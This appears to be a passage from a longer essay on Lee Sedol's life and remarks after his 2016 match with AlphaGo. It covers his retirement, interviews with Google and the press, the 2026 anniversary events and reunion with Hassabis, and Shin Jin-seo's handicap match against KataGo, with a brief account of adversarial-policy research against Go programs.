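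Research on later programs suggests that the gap matters in practice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that KataGo's own training had taken. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attacker still won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched more deeply, running 10 million simulations per move. KataGo's developer later added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death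 Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of programs of this type. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models as judges of chess positions, cites them alongside game four. The parallel is loose, because the attackers could query KataGo's network and practise against it at will, whereas Lee had played only three games against AlphaGo. The attacks also do not show that the error of game four survived, since KataGo keeps its lead after Move 78 despite losing to the ring trick.

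## What Lee and DeepMind have said of each other since 2019

### Lee's retirement and DeepMind's replies

Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019, at 36. He told Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, that he was retiring because AI had made him realise that he was not at the top "even if I become the number one through frantic efforts" (CNN, 2019). The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019) quotes him as saying that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

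In March 2016 Lee still believed that humans could challenge AlphaGo, but two later versions seem to have changed his mind. *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (Jo, 2026) reports a talk in which Lee said that AlphaGo Master had amazed him in 2017. When AlphaGo Zero appeared six months later, he said, he could no longer even be amazed, because he did not understand what its moves were for.

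Lee gave his fullest explanation in an August 2026 interview with the Korean business daily Financial News. In *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다* (Yeon, 2026), he says he had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show other players a way forward and inspire them. He could not do that once professionals had to study the programs and follow them, and the work lost its meaning for him.

Lee also played down his one win. He told Yonhap it was "due to a bug", according to Sophos' *Master Go player retires citing AI supremacy* (2019). Kim Seul-gi reports in *Lee Sedol* that he said on a Korean talk show the following June that luck had been on his side. "Bug" is misleading if it means a mistake in the code, since the problem was in what AlphaGo had learned. Luck is a more plausible explanation. If AlphaGo had a "delusion" in one game in five, as Silver recalled, an opponent would have a 67% chance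 of meeting at least one in a five-game match, but would still have to be good enough to take advantage of it.

Hassabis and Silver spoke more generously of Lee than he did of himself. In a statement to The Verge, Hassabis said that Lee had shown "true warrior spirit" against AlphaGo, congratulated him on a "legendary decade at the top of the game" and called him one of the greatest players of his generation. The statement did not address Lee's reason for retiring.

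Lex Fridman asked Silver about that reason in their 2020 interview, raising the "entity" remark. Silver began with Garry Kasparov, who had come to see his loss to Deep Blue as a success for everyone. He said Lee had understood this at once, and recalled that in his closing remarks in Seoul in 2016, Lee felt AlphaGo had opened his horizons and given him back his joy in Go. Lee may have been sincere both then and in 2019, since new moves can delight a player who expects to master them, and his later account suggests that he stopped expecting to.

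Silver added that he was sad about the retirement and that Lee would be remembered as "the last person to beat AlphaGo", since the next version beat other strong players 60–0. The Jakarta Post is less exact in calling Lee the only person to have won a game against the program, because Fan Hui also won two informal games.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver also called Move 78 "a piece of genius" and praised the way Lee probed AlphaGo for weaknesses. In game three, when Lee was losing, he created a double ko (two ko fights at once) "from nothing", knowing that Go programs had never handled such positions correctly. AlphaGo handled this one perfectly. Lee was deliberately looking for a fault before he found one in game four, so "luck" seems too modest.

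### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Lee's remark about an undefeatable entity has held up well for ordinary play, though it is not literally true, because human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the ring trick. Lee had planned to mark his retirement with a match against HanDol, a Korean program that had already beaten the country's top five players. He said in March 2026 that he had never played an AI on even terms since retiring. Kim Hyun-dong's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying, "Even when I started with a two-stone handicap, I still lost." He barely won a later game in which the program had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

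In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in Seoul under similar terms and won the three-game match 2–1. He started every game with two extra stones. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the stones' value at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and the rules barred it from computing while Shin was thinking. In 2016 Lee played AlphaGo without a handicap, and each had two hours per game.

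Cheon (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승* that Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5. If the two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 of those points in the second game and between 5 and 6 in the third. Shin said after the second game that he had come to win all three, but that after losing the first, he had thought even one win would be hard.

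Shin's two-stone handicap put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a 99% win rate, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He had the same head start in the game he lost. The win rate assumes that a program plays both sides, and even the best human can lose such a lead. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the match needed a two-stone handicap to be close, which supports Lee's remark more than it refutes it.

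At a conference in September 2026, Lee called the difference between himself and Shin "heaven and earth" and said he would need handicap stones against him, according to Jang (2026) in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*. He attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI, which today's professionals train with.

### What Lee told Google and The New York Times

On 19 March 2024 Lee visited Google Korea for its twentieth anniversary. Google published an article under his name that month, and Google Korea interviewed him. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) writes that he did not take the invitation to play AlphaGo seriously enough. He thought the match was a casual experiment that he would win easily, and realized how big it was only when it became public. This fits his confident forecast of February 2016. He remembers being amazed by AlphaGo's brilliance, and considers it creative as well as good at calculation.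 He is "quite optimistic" about AI in daily life, provided that people set clear principles and standards for it.

Asia Economy's interview, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, was less cheerful. In it, Lee said AlphaGo had none of the "game rhythm" that Go players talk about. He said playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and it was so good that he felt alienated. After the third loss he was exhausted but also more at ease, and he thought winning the fourth game had let him save face.

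Lee also told Google Korea that he had learned Go as an art, in which two people think alone and then meet to create a single work. He said learning from AI felt like looking at an answer sheet, which had its good points but left him with many regrets. He said the most important thing about AI was "speed control". If he were born again, he might still learn Go, but he was no longer sure he would turn professional. He added with a smile that making AI might be fine too.

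The English article includes Lee's optimism and his call for clear principles, but leaves out his alienation, his regrets and his wish to control the speed. It mentions only a benefit to teaching, that students can learn far more from games played by AI. It doesn't mention his retirement, and Google's editor introduces him as a professional player more than four years after he stopped being one. Google Korea let Lee express his doubts, so this was hardly censorship, but readers of the English article would not have known how mixed his feelings were.

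Lee spoke more frankly to The New York Times. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* quotes from that interview, which he gave at 41, so no earlier than March 2024. Losing to AI "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing", he said. He said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but a lot of that had disappeared since AI came. He was advising his 17-year-old daughter to study something AI could not easily replace, though he accepted that AI might also create jobs. "It may not be a happy ending," he told parents and students at an education fair in Seoul, saying that he had faced the problem early and others would face it too.

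Lee kept playing professionally for more than three and a half years after the match, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's conclusion that he retired because he was unable to accept defeat. His own explanation, that a Go player could no longer lead the way, fits better. It also explains why he spoke of his world collapsing, since he had lost his idea of what a great player was for.

Lee's accounts to Google and to the newspaper are compatible, since a person can admire AlphaGo, hope for good rules and still mourn what Go used to be. But he chose different parts of the story for each, and anyone who reads only one account will misunderstand him.

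### The tenth anniversary

On 9 March 2026, ten years to the day after game one, Lee returned to the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul as a guest of Enhans, a Korean AI startup. He asked the company's AI agent in ordinary language to build a Go program, which took it about 20 minutes, and then played several moves against the program. "It feels stronger than AlphaGo," he said, though a few moves at a product demonstration are weak evidence. He also told the audience that humans had competed against AI ten years earlier and were now entering "an era of collaboration".

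The next day Google DeepMind published *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an anniversary article by Hassabis with a short contribution from Lee. Hassabis presents AlphaGo as the start of the modern era of AI and traces a line from it to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won him and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. Lee calls AlphaGo "a roadmap from the future" and a clear signal of how the world was about to change. He had said much the same to the parents at the education fair, but as a warning that what happened to him would soon happen to others.

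Hassabis mentions Move 37 five times. He writes that it defined the match, was decisive in game two and gave a first glimpse of the creative spark that has since led to scientific breakthroughs. He says a later DeepMind program had "its own Move 37 moment" when it discovered a new way to multiply matrices. He never mentions Move 78 or that Lee won a game.

The day after the 2016 match, Hassabis credited Lee and AlphaGo with one brilliant move each. His later article leaves out Lee's, partly because a move found by a human has little relevance to what AlphaGo's methods did for science. DeepMind's website still praises that move, Move 78 of game four. But Hassabis also leaves out game four's lesson for science, that a very strong program can be wrong without any warning.

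He is more careful about creativity. Move 37 was only "a glimpse", he writes, because a truly inventive system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it. Very few people would count as creative by that standard, but it keeps him from claiming too much for one move.

### The reunion in Seoul

Lee and Hassabis met again on 29 April 2026 at the sixth Google for Korea, Google Korea's annual event. Asia Economy's *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea...Meets President Lee for AI Cooperation* (2026) had announced a special talk in which the two would recall the match and share behind-the-scenes stories. A full transcript does not seem to be public. The news reports quote a few sentences from each man but include no direct exchange between them and none of the promised stories.

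Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol* (2026) quotes Lee as calling the match "an incredible stroke of luck that became a turning point in my life". He said he had taken pride in playing creative Go, but AlphaGo made him see how limited his perspective was. When he spoke of luck on television in 2020, he meant the game he had won, but here he meant the whole match, including his four defeats.

This is very different from describing a collapsing world, but a turning point can be painful at the time and welcome ten years later. Lee was also speaking as the guest of honour at Google's own event, which may have influenced what he said. The English wording comes from an AI translation service, so the exact phrase may not be reliable.

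Hassabis gave Lee a plaque of appreciation. Asked about the match at the event with Lee, he chose Move 37 as its "most incredible moment" because it showed that AI can be creative, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). He had made the same choice in his March article. Yonhap's caption to the photograph of the plaque instead cites Lee's "dramatic victory in the fourth game".

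The reunion was part of a business trip. Financial News's *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) describes meetings with President Lee Jae Myung, the science ministry and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG. DeepMind also agreed to open an AI campus in Seoul. At the event, the president of Google Korea called the country the fastest-growing market in the Asia-Pacific region for Gemini, Google's AI model. These business interests don't make Hassabis's respect for Lee insincere, and he also marked the anniversary as a Go player, with a commemorative game against Shin Jin-seo the same day. Still, the memory of the match is valuable to Google in Korea, and Lee's friendliness adds to that value.

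### Lee on Go and work

Lee's other talks of 2026 were mostly about what AI had done to his profession. On 16 July, the day before Shin's first game against KataGo, he spoke to chief executives at a Federation of Korean Industries forum on Jeju Island. He said it had become almost impossible for lower-ranked professionals to beat the top ones, who understood and used AI better. He had expected AI to raise the level of all players until nobody dominated any more. He predicted that AI would create a "gap society" outside Go too, divided between people who use it actively and those who only ask it questions.

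In Jo's report of the talk, Lee gave no figures for this. A widening gap at the top of Go would not be enough to support his argument, because strong players may simply have more time to study, with or without AI. In September he offered an explanation, saying that a player who understands about three of every ten moves that AI suggests can compete with the best. If he is right, good programs would not bring players closer together, because everyone can get the same suggestions but few can use them.

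Lee also made his most hopeful remark about Go in the September talk. He said that after years of studying AI, players understood Go much better and had begun to play human Go again. In the interview Financial News had published nine days earlier, he repeated his complaint about the answer sheet and said that art has no right answer and should not have one. That complaint was about how people learn Go, whereas his hope was about what the best players can do once they have learned. Jang gives no example of a move or style that Lee would count as human Go, so it is hard to tell how far the recovery goes.

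In the August interview Lee laughed and called himself, in a way, the first person to lose his job in the AI era. He had lost his reason for doing the job, but no program had replaced him, and people still play Go professionally. Shin earned 250 million won and a car for beating KataGo. Since retiring, Lee has written books, designed board games, appeared on television and taught at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. He told Yeon that he was still looking for his main occupation.

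### Lee on DeepMind

No report of these interviews and talks, in Korean or English, quotes Lee criticising DeepMind or Google directly. He came closest when, speaking to Google Korea, he called for "speed control" of AI in general.

Lee did not criticise DeepMind at Google's events in 2024 and 2026, but that means little because guests seldom criticise their hosts. It is more telling that he did not blame the company when he spoke to The New York Times, the industry federation and Financial News about lost jobs, lost meaning and growing inequality. He may think that somebody would have built such a program anyway, though he has not said so in these interviews.

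Lee told Financial News that he would "of course" play AlphaGo again if he could go back to 2016, and that it was a great honour to have been the first to face it, though Fan Hui had played it before him. He regretted knowing too little about AI and preparing too little, and thought that better preparation might have changed a lot. Nine days later, at AI World, a conference run by the newspaper and the science ministry, he said he would advise his 2016 self to prepare.

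Lee could have done only so much with so little material on AlphaGo, and he had no way to find out about the delusions that DeepMind's team already knew of. But he could have learned more about how such programs fail and practised drawing them into unfamiliar positions.
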